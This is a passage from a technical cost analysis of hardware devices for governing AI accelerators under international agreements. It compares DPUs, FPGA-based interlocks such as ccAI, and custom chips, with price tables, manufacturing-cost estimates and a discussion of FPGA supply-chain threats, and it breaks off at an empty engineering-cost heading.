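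At SHI's July prices, the DPU cost $3,712 more than the ConnectX-7, although both cards handle 400 Gb/s in total and connect to the server through 16 lanes of PCIe 5.0. The difference covers the cores, the memory, the management controller, the second port and the encryption, plus any extra profit Nvidia can earn on a more specialised product.

A guarantee processor might not need all of this hardware. The 32 GB of memory is about a thousand times the size of Petrie and Aarne's log for a million accelerators. But the cores are far too slow to recheck the accelerator's work, as the full version of their proposal requires. Rechecking one block of a Blackwell chip takes about 62 trillion operations per second, so each of the 16 cores would have to do almost 4 trillion. At an assumed 3 GHz, that is about 1,300 operations per clock cycle, far more than a general-purpose core can do. A DPU could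 still do the slower random checks that appear sufficient for large training runs.

### Nitro, FPGA cards and small security chips

Amazon's Nitro system is a useful precedent because it already uses cards as a security boundary in a very large cloud business. Petrie and Aarne explain that Nitro moves security-sensitive operations off the main processor and onto network cards, which helps keep customers' virtual machines separate from each other. Other cloud companies have similar systems but publish less about them. Amazon also replaces Nvidia's network cards with its own in its version of the 72-accelerator Blackwell rack.

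Amazon makes Nitro cards for its own servers, so they have no catalogue price like the ones above. The rental price of an Amazon server can't be used instead, because it also covers the processor, memory, building, electricity and staff. Nitro shows that a card can serve as a security boundary at scale, but it is little help in estimating what such a card would cost.

Amazon's security problem is also easier, because the owner of the building is not the adversary. Amazon mainly has to stop customers from interfering with one another or with Amazon itself.

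FPGA SmartNICs are network cards with packet-processing logic that the buyer can change. They would be a better comparison than a DPU for an FPGA-based interlock, because their price includes the board, memory and cooling as well as the FPGA. But a standard card may have too few lanes or too little logic for AES-GCM at 800 Gb/s.

Small security chips are comparable only to the part of the processor that runs the rules. A root-of-trust chip stores keys and checks that a computer starts with approved software, and a server-management chip monitors the board and lets an operator control it remotely. Petrie and Aarne think that existing designs, including the TPM chips found in many computers, could meet at least a minimal version of the guarantee processor's requirements. Neither kind of chip sits on the main data path, so their prices could help to estimate the cost of running the rules but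 would be almost no help in estimating the cost of a line-rate link.

Speeds in the table are for one direction. A dash means no price is given here, though some of those prices may be public.

| Device | Function | Line rate | What it lacks | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0 retimer, Astera | Resends signals | 512 Gb/s | Packet inspection, encryption, rules | $92.52 for one, $69.08 each for 120 (distributor, February 2026, Mouser) |
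| PCIe 6.0 retimer, Marvell | Resends signals | 1,024 Gb/s | Packet inspection, encryption, rules | – |
| PCIe 6.0 switch, Astera | Routes packets | 32 to 320 lanes at 64 Gb/s | Encryption, governance rules | – |
| ConnectX-7 | Network card, encryption off | 400 Gb/s | Encryption, open design, independent rules | $2,241 list, $1,823 selling (July 2026, SHI) |
| ConnectX-8 | Network card with encryption | 800 Gb/s | Open design, independent rules | $2,768 list (SHI), $2,080 selling (Saitech), both June 2026 |
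| ConnectX-9 | Network card | 800 Gb/s | Open design, independent rules | – |
| BlueField-3 B3220 | DPU with encryption | 2 × 200 Gb/s | Open design, speed, fast checker | $8,430 list (SHI, July 2026), $3,505 to $6,846 selling (three resellers, May to July 2026) |
| BlueField-4 | DPU with encryption | 800 Gb/s | Open design, fast checker | – |
| AMD Pensando | DPU | Depends on model | Open design, fast checker | – |
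| FPGA SmartNIC | Reprogrammable network card | Depends on model | Governance logic, perhaps lanes or capacity | – |
| Root-of-trust chip | Stores keys, checks software | Off the data path | Line-rate link, encryption of traffic | – |
| Server-management chip | Monitors and controls the board | Off the data path | Line-rate link, encryption of traffic | – |
| Amazon Nitro | Security boundary on a card | Depends on model | Independence from the owner | Not sold separately |

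An interlock on the host link would cost somewhere between the retimer (about $70) and the ConnectX-8 (about $2,000) if its maker had similar volume and costs. A price for a 32-lane PCIe switch would narrow this range more than any other figure missing from the table.

### From selling price to manufacturing cost

A developer that designed its own chip would pay for manufacturing and engineering, but not another chipmaker's profit. A company's gross margin allows a rough estimate of the manufacturing part. It is the share of revenue left after the company has paid for the goods it sold. Astera Labs reported a gross margin of 73.3% for the second quarter of 2026, so its goods cost it 26.7% of what its customers paid. Applying this to Mouser's price for 120 retimers gives:

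$69.08 × (1 − 0.733) = $18.44

The main weakness of this estimate is that it uses Astera's average margin across all its products. Astera told investors in 2025 that its hardware modules have slightly lower margins than its bare chips, according to Statementdog's *Astera Labs Inc (ALAB) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025). If that is still true, the retimer probably has an above-average margin and costs less than $18 to make. The average also changes from quarter to quarter. It was 76.3% in the first quarter of 2026, which would imply a manufacturing cost of $16.37 for the same chip at the same price.

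The calculation also overstates what Astera receives per retimer, because the distributor keeps a share of the $69.08 and large customers that negotiate directly presumably pay less. If Astera received half of Mouser's price on average, the manufacturing cost would be about $9. The cost could also be higher. SemiAnalysis' *Astera Labs IPO*, an analysts' report, puts the gross margins of Broadcom and Marvell in this market at over 65%, and a 65% margin on the full $69.08 would give a cost of $24. The retimer therefore probably costs between $9 and $24 to make.

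Nvidia's network cards are harder to convert from price to cost, because most of Nvidia's revenue comes from accelerators and its company-wide margin could be far from its margin on network cards. The figures below instead assume a margin of 50% to 75%. The lower end allows for the memory, connectors and other parts that Nvidia buys from suppliers. The figures also treat the reseller's price as if Nvidia received all of it, so they are more likely to be too high than too low.

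| Device | Selling price used | Assumed gross margin | Estimated manufacturing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7, 400 Gb/s | $1,823 | 50–75% | $460–$910 |
| ConnectX-8, 800 Gb/s | $2,080 | 50–75% | $520–$1,040 |
| BlueField-3 B3220 | $3,505–$5,535 | 50–75% | $880–$2,770 |

Most of the rest of the price covers operating expenses rather than profit. Astera Labs (2026) reported a gross margin of 75.7% and an operating margin of 20.3% for the whole of 2025. The difference, about 55% of revenue, paid for research, engineering, sales and administration. At those margins, the price of a $69 retimer would include about $17 for manufacturing, $38 for those other expenses and $14 of operating profit. A non-profit developer with Astera's volume and costs would still have to charge about $55.

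### Would a security processor cost as much as a DPU?

A network-port security processor looks much like a DPU, but several differences would push its cost above or below a DPU's price. The most important is the size of the production run.

Nvidia can spread the engineering cost of a DPU over sales to many kinds of data centre. A security processor would sell only to operators that had agreed, or whose governments had agreed, to use one. Suppose it cost as much to make as the estimate above for a ConnectX-8, and its developer spent $100 million on engineering. That is the top of Petrie and Aarne's range for the whole programme, not counting the extra work of finishing the chip.

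| Devices made | Engineering per device | Engineering plus manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $10,520–$11,040 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $1,520–$2,040 |
| 1,000,000 | $100 | $620–$1,140 |

At 10,000 devices, each security processor would cost more than a BlueField-3, even at list price. It would match the price of the cheapest BlueField-3 cited above at roughly 33,000 to 41,000 devices, and would cost less than that at 100,000. These figures include no profit for the developer. A company would want some profit, but a publicly funded programme could sell at cost.

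Auditing would probably add more to the engineering cost than to the cost of each unit. Auditors would have to destroy some chips to scan them, but destroying one in a hundred would raise the cost per surviving chip by only about 1%. Designing a chip that outsiders can check would cost more, because the developer may have to avoid or replace proprietary circuit designs that Nvidia can reuse from one product to the next. Using several processors and comparing their outputs might be cheap for a small chip that only checks the rules. But if the chips came from different manufacturers, as Petrie and Aarne also suggest, covering the whole data path this way would multiply both the silicon and the design work.

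Protection against tampering would add to both. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to withstand voltage glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs the power supply to make a security check fail, and to avoid leaking its keys through variations in timing or power use. Protecting the encryption engines this way takes extra circuitry. If it tripled their area, the 14 engines for the network port would grow from 3–6 mm² to 9–18 mm², which could double the size of the chip estimated in section 2.

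Products built for high physical security would be a better guide to this part of the cost than a DPU. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale in 2025 with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, all from IBM or Private Machines. The prices of these devices would include a tamper-responsive enclosure, which the costs here leave out, so they could not replace the DPU's price without adjustment.

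## What would an FPGA version cost?

A research team has already built most of a host-link interlock on an FPGA. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that sits on the PCIe connection between a server and one accelerator and filters, encrypts and checks packets. The device is meant to protect a cloud customer's data and models from the cloud provider. A governance device would have a different purpose but need much of the same circuitry, so the design shows roughly how large an FPGA it would require.

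### How ccAI works

ccAI has a hardware part, the PCIe Security Controller, and a software part, the Adaptor, which runs on the host inside a protected virtual machine. To send data to the accelerator, the Adaptor encrypts them and leaves them in a shared area of memory. The controller intercepts the packets on their way to the accelerator, decrypts them and passes on the plain version. Results return the same way, and the controller encrypts them before they reach the host.

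The controller has three main parts.

- **Packet filter.** This reads the header of each packet and looks it up in two tables. The first table blocks packets from unauthorised senders. The second uses the packet's type, sender, receiver and memory address to choose one of three treatments: full encryption with an integrity check, an integrity check alone, or no processing.
- **Packet handlers.** These carry out the chosen treatment. They include the AES-GCM engine, a store of keys and counters, and a unit that matches each packet to its authentication tag, which arrives separately. Another unit resets the accelerator after each job, so that the next user can't read leftover data.
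- **Root of trust.** This runs on Arm processor cores built into the FPGA. It checks the FPGA's configuration file at start-up, holds the keys and signs reports on the state of the device.

The controller and the accelerator share a sealed chassis with pressure and temperature sensors, and the signed reports cover the sensor readings.

In ccAI, the customer writes the filter's rules. Under a treaty, the customer may be the party under inspection, so a governance version would need rules written by someone else. It would also need to replace or strengthen the protected virtual machine, because a state that owns the server could attack it physically. Finally, it would need flexHEG's features for counting the accelerator's operations and rechecking its work, which ccAI lacks.

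### How much it slowed the accelerators

Wang and colleagues tested the controller with five accelerators: Nvidia's A100, T4 and RTX 4090, Tenstorrent's N150d and Enflame's S60. Each controller served one accelerator. All the tests ran language models that were already trained. The reported slowdown was 0.05% to 5.67%, though their charts also show a 6.13% increase in the delay before the first word of an answer.

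On the A100, the slowdown was below 1% when the model answered up to six questions at once and above 5% when it answered 24 or more. With a fixed, small workload, the five accelerators slowed by 0.3% to 2.4%.

These results may not carry over to a frontier accelerator. The A100 tests used PCIe 4.0 at most, which has half the speed of PCIe 5.0 and a quarter of the speed of PCIe 6.0. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown with larger models to their prototype's limited PCIe bandwidth. Their chart shows the controller's overhead rising from 0.68% to 4.55% when they halved the link speed, and staying at about that level when they also halved the number of lanes. They nevertheless conclude that a slower link does not make the overhead worse. They did not test training, which might load the link differently from answering questions.

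The low figures also depend on the host. An early version took roughly eight to ten times as long to produce an answer. Wang and colleagues fixed this by batching requests, using the host processor's built-in AES instructions and giving encryption more processor cores. The host therefore does some of the work, and a bill of materials for the controller does not include the cost of that work.

### How much of the FPGA it fills

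The controller uses 218,600 lookup tables, 195,700 registers and 630 memory blocks. The packet handlers use 80% of the lookup tables (175,500), and the packet filter uses 11,300. The root of trust uses none because it runs on the built-in cores. A PCIe switch, clocks and connections use most of the rest.

Wang and colleagues used an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA, and the product page they cite is for the F-Series 027. Intel's *Agilex™ 7 FPGAs and SoCs F-Series* lists 912,800 adaptive logic modules and 13,272 memory blocks for that model. Each logic module can hold up to two lookup tables, so the controller needs between 109,300 and 218,600 modules, depending on how many tables share a module. That is 12% to 24% of the FPGA's logic, and the controller also uses 5% of the memory blocks.

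A much smaller FPGA would hold the same design. Intel's F-Series 012 has 399,500 logic modules, and the controller would fill 27% to 55% of them. The cheaper Agilex 5 family might have enough logic too. Macnica, a distributor, lists an E-Series model with 222,400 modules, although the controller could fill nearly all of them. But much of this family has PCIe links that are too slow. Macnica says the faster D-Series has an eight-lane PCIe 4.0 connection, which has half the bandwidth of the one ccAI used on the A100.

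A frontier accelerator needs a larger design than ccAI. The table below scales ccAI's logic in proportion to link speed and adds 40% to the packet handlers for moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys. The 40% is an upper estimate, because the handlers also contain circuits that don't grow with key length. The calculation assumes that ccAI can encrypt a full 16-lane PCIe 4.0 link in both directions. If it can't, a device that keeps up with the link at full speed would need more logic than the table shows.

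| Link | Lookup tables | Share of a 912,800-module FPGA |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe 4.0, as built | 219,000 | 12–24% |
| PCIe 5.0 | 578,000 | 32–63% |
| PCIe 6.0 | 1.16 million | 63–127% |
| 800 Gb/s port | 903,000 | 49–99% |
| NVLink, Hopper | 4.1 million | 220–440% |
| NVLink, Blackwell | 8.1 million | 440–890% |
| NVLink, Rubin | 16 million | 890–1,780% |

Developers rarely fill an FPGA completely, because the last connections become hard to route and the circuit slows down. With a practical limit of 80% full, PCIe 5.0 fits on one FPGA of this size, and an 800 Gb/s port may or may not.

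Wang and colleagues left side-channel attacks out of their threat model. If protection against these attacks tripled the size of the packet handlers, the PCIe 5.0 design would grow to about 1.6 million lookup tables and take up at least 85% of the FPGA. The developer would then probably have to buy a larger one.

### What these FPGAs sell for

Neither the ccAI paper nor the conference slides by Wang and colleagues give a price, although the slides describe ccAI as a released product. For a PCIe 5.0 link, the FPGA to price would be the I-Series 027 rather than the F-Series 027, whose PCIe connections run at PCIe 4.0 speed. The I-Series 027 has the same amount of logic and faster links. An interlock needs two 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connections, and the version of the chip on Intel's development kit has three, according to the *Agilex™ 7 FPGA I-Series Development Kit User Guide* (2024).

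The distributor DigiKey sells development kits with these FPGAs. Each kit contains a finished board, cables and a power supply, and engineers use it to test a design before making their own board. All prices here are single-unit list prices.

- DigiKey's *Agilex 7 I-Series SoC FPGA PCIe Card*, with an I-Series 027, cost €8,636.20 in December 2025.
- DigiKey's *Agilex 7 I-Series SoC FPGA Transceiver-SoC*, a larger kit with the same model of FPGA, cost €10,847.44 before tax in April 2026.
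- DigiKey's *Agilex 7 F-Series SoC FPGA PCIe Card*, with the smaller F-Series 014, cost €6,115.03 before tax in May 2026. An older version, now out of production, was $6,995 at DigiKey in April.

The two F-Series prices imply an exchange rate of about $1.14 to the euro. At that rate, the I-Series card costs about $9,900 and the transceiver kit about $12,400.

A kit's price is only a rough guide to the price of the FPGA on it. The kit includes many other parts, so its price can overstate the chip's. But chipmakers sometimes sell kits cheaply to attract developers, so a bare chip's catalogue price can be higher than the kit's. A finished FPGA card made for data centres would be a better comparison, and a price for one from a known date would improve the estimates below.

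The closest public evidence on volume discounts is the price of Astera's retimer, which was 25% lower per unit in an order of 120 than in an order of one. A similar discount on the I-Series card would bring its price to about $7,400. An order for 10,000 FPGAs should get a larger discount, but how much larger depends on whether the buyer could credibly switch to another maker.

The estimates below therefore assume a low, middle and high contract price for each I-Series 027 in an order of 10,000. These prices are $2,000, $5,000 and $10,000, or about 20%, 50% and 100% of the price of the PCIe card.

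### Parts for the host link

The remaining parts are more ordinary. The board needs power regulators because an FPGA uses several voltages and draws a large current at the lowest one. It also needs clock chips to time the PCIe lanes, flash memory to hold the configuration file, and a connector on each side of the FPGA.

The device needs little external memory. Holding PCIe 5.0 traffic for 10 microseconds takes 0.64 MB in each direction, and the FPGA's own memory blocks hold about 32 MB. A few gigabytes of ordinary memory would be enough for the Arm cores, their software and the log of operations.

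A separate root-of-trust chip is optional, since ccAI runs this function on the FPGA. But a separate chip should cost little and would let the device check the FPGA's configuration without relying on the FPGA. The middle and high values below include one, while the low value allows only for a very basic chip.

The figures are in dollars per device for an order of 10,000. The FPGA's price comes from the listings above, and every other row is an assumption.

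| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Memory | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| Power conversion | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| Clocks | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| Flash | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Root-of-trust chip | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Circuit board | 50 | 150 | 400 |
| Connectors, cables and heatsink | 40 | 100 | 250 |
| Assembly and test | 60 | 200 | 600 |
| **Total** | **2,230** | **5,660** | **11,800** |

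The FPGA makes up 85% to 90% of the total, so errors in the other rows have little effect on it. Doubling all the other rows in the middle column would add only $660. For comparison, the ConnectX-8 card, including its main chip, probably costs Nvidia $520 to $1,040 to make.

The high total is above $9,900, the price at which anyone can buy a single I-Series card. It could be right only if the card sells at a loss or the FPGA's maker gives large buyers very little discount. The true cost is therefore more likely to be in the lower half of the range, though a developer could not count on that before getting a quote.

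An older accelerator with a PCIe 4.0 link would need a less expensive FPGA. ccAI's logic would fill 22% to 45% of an F-Series 014, and the F-Series card costs 29% less than the I-Series card. If the chip prices differ by the same proportion, the middle total would fall to about $4,200.

Newer accelerators would need a faster FPGA. Altera, which took over Intel's FPGA business, lists PCIe 5.0 as the I-Series' standard on its product page *Agilex™ 7 FPGA and SoC FPGA I-Series*, but Blackwell and Rubin use PCIe 6.0. The link could fall back to PCIe 5.0, but the accelerator would lose half its bandwidth to the host. To run at full PCIe 6.0 speed, the developer would need an FPGA with PCIe 6.0 connections and up to twice as much logic, which would probably cost more than the middle value here.

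### The network port

An FPGA would need more lanes for an 800 Gb/s port than the eight counted in section 2, which assumed 200 Gb/s per lane. Intel's *Agilex™ 7 FPGAs and SoCs Device Overview* (2025) gives 116 Gb/s as the top speed of an Agilex 7 lane and calls this the highest in the industry. An FPGA with these lanes would need eight on each side, or 16 in all. If the network equipment uses 200 Gb/s lanes, the board would also need converter chips.

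The FPGA's built-in Ethernet blocks are another limit. Intel lists them at up to 400 Gb/s for the I-Series 027, so the simplest design would treat the port as two 400 Gb/s links, as the ConnectX-8 already does on Ethernet. For a single 800 Gb/s link, the developer would have to build or license an Ethernet block that uses some of the configurable logic also needed for encryption.

Replacing the network card would be even harder. One PCIe 5.0 connection is too slow for the port, so the device would need either two such connections to the server or an FPGA with PCIe 6.0.

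Built-in encryption blocks could save most of the configurable logic. Some Agilex 7 models have blocks that support AES in GCM mode. Intel lists two on the I-Series 019 and 023, four on the 035, 040 and 041, and none on the 027. To encrypt an 800 Gb/s port in both directions, each of the four blocks on a larger model would have to handle 400 Gb/s. If they are slower, the developer could split the traffic between the blocks and configurable logic.

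AMD's Versal Premium FPGAs also have built-in encryption and may well suit the network port better than Agilex 7. A volume quote for a Versal Premium model with enough encryption capacity would be the best single check on the estimate below.

The 040 has 50% more logic than the 027, so the middle and high values assume that an FPGA for the network port costs 50% more than one for the host link. This is probably cautious, since the I-Series card costs only 41% more than the F-Series card even though its FPGA has 87% more logic and faster PCIe. The low value assumes that built-in encryption lets the developer use an FPGA that costs no more than the one for the host link. The middle row of the table covers converter chips and any extra network modules, and its figures are assumptions.

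| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | 2,000 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| Converters and network modules | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Other parts, as for the host link | 230 | 660 | 1,800 |
| **Total** | **2,330** | **8,660** | **18,800** |

The middle total is about four times the $2,080 selling price of a ConnectX-8, even though Nvidia's price includes its engineering costs and profit. A developer would pay this premium for the freedom to change the circuit and let outsiders read it. The low total is close to the ConnectX-8's price, but reaching it would take both a large discount and a small FPGA.

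### The scale-up links

No single Agilex 7 FPGA can handle the scale-up case. Even Hopper's NVLink needs 72 lanes of about 100 Gb/s each on the interlock. Intel lists up to 56 of the faster lanes on the I-Series 027, with a maximum speed of 116 Gb/s, and probably not all of them can run at that speed. Blackwell's lanes run at 200 Gb/s, which no Agilex 7 FPGA supports.

A developer could divide NVLink's 18 connections on Hopper or Blackwell among several FPGAs, using converter chips for the faster lanes. If each FPGA is 80% full, the logic estimate gives three to six I-Series 027s per Hopper accelerator, six to 12 per Blackwell and 12 to 23 per Rubin. At $2,000 to $10,000 each, the FPGAs alone would cost $6,000 to $60,000 per Hopper accelerator and $12,000 to $120,000 per Blackwell. FPGA models with built-in encryption would reduce these numbers, but each accelerator would still need several.

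NVLink's proprietary format is an obstacle in addition to cost. Wang and colleagues say their design could move to connectors other than PCIe if the packets have readable headers and an open format. If Nvidia agreed to help, asking for a custom chip or a change to the accelerator would make more sense than surrounding each accelerator with FPGAs.

FPGAs could still be useful for a prototype that tests the packet handling on one or two NVLink connections, at a fraction of full speed, before anyone pays for a custom chip.

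### Engineering cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate that the guarantee processor's circuit block would take 10 to 40 person-years, which is a reasonable basis for the cost of designing and testing the circuit. The table assumes 25 person-years in total in the middle case and a cost of $300,000 per person-year, including overheads. It assigns 40% of the effort to logic design and 60% to verification in the low and middle cases, with nearly the same split in the high case.

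The other rows are also assumptions, with software taking 2 to 10 person-years and board design 1 to 6. The table's costs are in millions of dollars and are for the host-link device.

| Work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic design | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Verification | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Device and host software | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Board design | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Licensed circuit blocks | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
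| Prototypes and lab equipment | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Outside review and certification | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **4.6** | **12.4** | **25.8** |

ccAI suggests that a basic prototype would cost less than this. Its 11 authors produced a working controller and about 3,100 lines of host software. But a prototype does not have to withstand a state's attacks or run for years in thousands of servers, and most of the money in the table goes on making the device reliable and convincing others that it is secure.

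The cost of licensed blocks depends on whether auditors must be able to read them. Altera lists an AES block from Design Gateway that runs at up to 25.6 GB/s on the I-Series. Matching one direction of a PCIe 5.0 link would take three copies. The block uses XTS, a mode meant for storage, so it can't substitute for AES-GCM. Design Gateway supplies it as encrypted code, so a developer who wanted readable code would have to negotiate for it, probably at a higher price, or write the block from scratch.

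The next table adds the cost of engineering to the cost of parts for the host-link device, in dollars. Every row uses the parts price for 10,000 units, so the first row is too low and the last is probably too high.

| Devices made | Engineering per device | Parts plus engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,600–25,800 | 6,830–37,600 |
| 10,000 | 460–2,580 | 2,690–14,380 |
| 100,000 | 46–258 | 2,276–12,058 |

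In the middle case, 10,000 devices would cost about $6,900 each, including $1,240 for engineering. Above that volume, only a lower FPGA price could reduce the cost much further. The FPGA therefore suits a pilot, and a custom chip becomes more attractive as the number of devices grows.

### Is an FPGA easier to trust?

Petrie and Aarne see FPGAs as easier to audit and harder to sabotage, but the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a guide for makers of military equipment, lists ten threats to FPGAs. For example, an attacker might supply counterfeit chips, hide a malicious function in a licensed design block or swap the configuration file. An attacker could also alter the FPGA maker's design software or the FPGA family itself.

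Several of the guide's countermeasures would suit a governance device. The NSA tells developers to accept licensed blocks only as readable source code, which would rule out the Design Gateway block as sold. It also tells them to have two security-cleared reviewers examine that code, unless a Defense Department body has already done so. The FPGA must check a digital signature every time it loads its configuration, and a separate team must check the work of the team that assembles the board. Two governments could adapt these rules by each supplying one of the teams.

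Threats to the FPGA itself are harder to counter. The published design describes what the developer put into the configurable logic, but the lookup tables, wiring, PCIe circuits and Arm cores are fixed silicon from a single company. Auditors would have to trust that company or inspect its chips. If someone altered an FPGA family during its design, the only countermeasure the guide lists is to consult the Joint Federated Assurance Center. This is an American defence organisation, so China or Russia would be unlikely to trust its assurances.

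The guide also assumes a weaker attacker than an international agreement would face. At this level of assurance, the NSA plans for a team that spends about 50 person-years on the attack and has one insider with a security clearance. Under the guide, a defence that relies on making attacks harder is good enough if breaking it would take a nation's resources, but the attacker in a treaty would be a nation.

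The guide warns that publicly known techniques can defeat the signature checks on configuration files for some FPGAs. It cites *The Unpatchable Silicon*, a 2020 paper by Ender, Moradi and Paar, who broke the encryption of configuration files on an older Xilinx family. Because an FPGA can accept new rules after delivery, an attacker who defeats its signature check can load malicious ones.

Making the device auditable would also add to the parts cost. Built-in encryption blocks and processor cores save configurable logic, but auditors can't read them as source code. If the parties insisted on readable encryption circuits, the network port might need the larger FPGA in the middle estimate, whereas built-in blocks might allow a smaller one. Taking a majority vote among three FPGAs, as Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024, would raise the middle parts cost of the host-link device from $5,660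 to at least $15,660. Three FPGAs from the same maker could share the same hidden flaw, so the vote would protect better with chips from different makers.

FPGAs are harder to target for sabotage than custom chips because a buyer can order them through ordinary channels without revealing their purpose, so a saboteur would not know which ones to alter. This advantage may justify the higher price in a small deployment between parties who distrust each other's factories. The parties must still trust the FPGA's maker, however, so they get only part of the independence that an external processor is meant to provide.

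## What would a custom chip cost, and when is it cheaper than an FPGA?

A custom chip for the host link would probably cost between $11 and $117 to make, while the FPGA it replaces would cost $2,000 to $10,000. But the developer would first have to spend tens of millions of dollars on design and masks. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on building custom chips from smaller pieces, gives the usual formula for combining the two kinds of cost:

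cost per unit = cost of making one unit + (one-off cost ÷ number of units)

### From wafer to die

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer, normally 300 mm across, and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The developer pays by the wafer, so the cost of each die depends on how many working dies it yields.

The circuits sized in section 2 would take 12 to 26 mm² for PCIe 6.0 or 8 to 15 mm² for an 800 Gb/s port. A checker at the full flexHEG target adds 8 to 20 mm². If the processor cores and memory connections take another 5 to 15 mm², the whole die would be 21 to 61 mm² with either interface. The example here uses 100 mm² to leave room for side-channel protection and spare capacity. An interlock for Blackwell's NVLink would be 79 to 167 mm².

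Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, estimate the number of dies, N, from the wafer's diameter, D, and the die's area, A:

N = π(D/2)² ÷ A − πD ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 100 mm² die, this gives 707 − 67 = 640 dies.

Some of these dies will have defects. The share that work is called the yield, Y:

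Y = (1 + dA/α)^(−α)

Here d is the number of defects per square centimetre, A is the area in square centimetres, and α describes how much the defects cluster. With 0.1 defects per cm² and α = 3, the yield is (1 + 0.1/3)^(−3), or 90.6%, which leaves 580 working dies. Clustering hardly matters for a die this small, since any α from 1 to 8 gives 579 to 581 working dies.

Estimates of the defect rate differ widely. Du and colleagues use 0.03 to 0.05 for a 28-nanometre process. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool for estimating chip costs, uses 0.5, but counts only the part of the die where a defect would cause a fault (64% in a 7-nanometre process). With α = 3, the *CATCH* figures give 472 working dies. Each die would then cost 23% more than in the example, an increase of only a few dollars.

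Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs $17,000 in 4NP, the process that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses for Blackwell. The die in the example would therefore cost:

$17,000 ÷ 580 = $29

### An older or a newer process?

Older processes have cheaper wafers and masks, but the circuits take up more space. The table compares the processes for a 100 mm² die, using the 90.6% yield for each.

| Process | Wafer price | Cost per working die | Mask set |
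|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $5,000 | $9 | $1–2 million |
| 12 nm | $4,000 | $7 | $4 million (14/16 nm) |
| 7 nm | $9,200 | $16 | $8 million to over $10 million |
| 4NP (5 nm class) | $17,000 | $29 | Between the 7 nm and 3 nm prices |
| 3 nm | $20,000 | $34 | Approaching $40 million |

The 28 nm wafer price comes from Du and colleagues. The 12 nm and 7 nm prices come from Graening and colleagues' costs per square millimetre, which they took from an older source. The 12 nm wafer is oddly cheaper than the 28 nm one, so at least one of those prices is probably out of date. The 3 nm price comes from TrendForce's *TSMC to Implement a Significant Price Hike* (2025).

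Some of the mask prices are even older. Course slides by Baas at the University of California, Davis, quote prices for 28 nm, 14/16 nm and 7 nm that AMD's chief technology officer gave in 2016. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, written in mid-2022, gives the upper price for 7 nm and the price for 3 nm.

New orders will cost more than these wafer prices. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reported increases of roughly 5% to 10% in 2026, including at 7 nm. CNA's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10% in 2027* relayed a Nikkei Asia report of 5% to 10% increases from the start of 2027, with up to 10% for 12, 16 and 28 nm. Sims's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* reported that TSMC might also charge 10% to 15% extra on orders beyond a customer's original forecast. If the 2026 and 2027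 increases are separate, a late order for a 7 nm wafer could cost as much as $12,800 instead of $9,200, which would add $6 to the cost of a 100 mm² die.

A 7 nm wafer costs more than a 12 nm wafer, but its smaller circuits make up for much of the difference. Suppose a chip needs 50 mm² in 7 nm and twice that in 12 nm. The 7 nm wafer would produce 1,255 working dies at $7.33 each, and the 12 nm wafer would produce 580 at $6.90 each. Because the die costs are so close, the main financial difference is the masks, which cost $4 million to $6 million less in 12 nm. On cost alone, the best choice is therefore the oldest process that can run the required lanes, although the chip would probably use more power.

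A limited search found no published minimum process for each lane speed. Our working assumptions are that 12 nm is enough for PCIe 5.0 lanes at 32 Gb/s, that 7 nm is enough for PCIe 6.0 lanes at 64 Gb/s and network lanes at 100 Gb/s, and that lanes at 200 Gb/s need 5 nm or newer. Under these assumptions, the host link can use 7 nm, or 12 nm if it supports only PCIe 5.0, while a network port with 200 Gb/s lanes needs the 5 nm class, as does NVLink on Blackwell. Companies that license lane designs could quickly confirm or correct these assumptions.

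### From die to finished chip

The developer must also test the die, package it and test it again. Graening and colleagues estimate the cost of a test by multiplying the test machine's cost per second by the number of test patterns, the clock cycles per pattern and the length of a cycle. With 20,000 patterns of 5,000 10-nanosecond cycles, the basic logic test takes one second. Checking the high-speed lanes takes longer, so the middle case in the table below allows for a minute or more.

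The table covers host-link chips made in a 7 nm process. The low column uses a 25 mm² die and a $9,200 wafer, the middle a 50 mm² die and an $11,000 wafer, and the high a 100 mm² die and a $12,800 wafer with the higher defect rate. The other rows are assumptions. All figures are manufacturing costs in dollars.

| Part of the cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working die | 4 | 9 | 27 |
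| Package | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Testing | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Chips that fail the final test | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Royalties on licensed designs | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| **Total** | **11** | **39** | **117** |

The middle figure is plausible compared with the $9 to $24 estimated for a PCIe 5.0 retimer, which has the same number of lanes but much less logic. In the middle case, packaging costs more than twice as much as the silicon.

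The device still needs a board, power regulators, connectors and assembly. If these cost the same as they do on the FPGA device, the middle estimate for the whole device is about $700, and the custom chip accounts for less than 6% of it. In that case, a simpler board could save much more than a smaller die.

### Engineering cost

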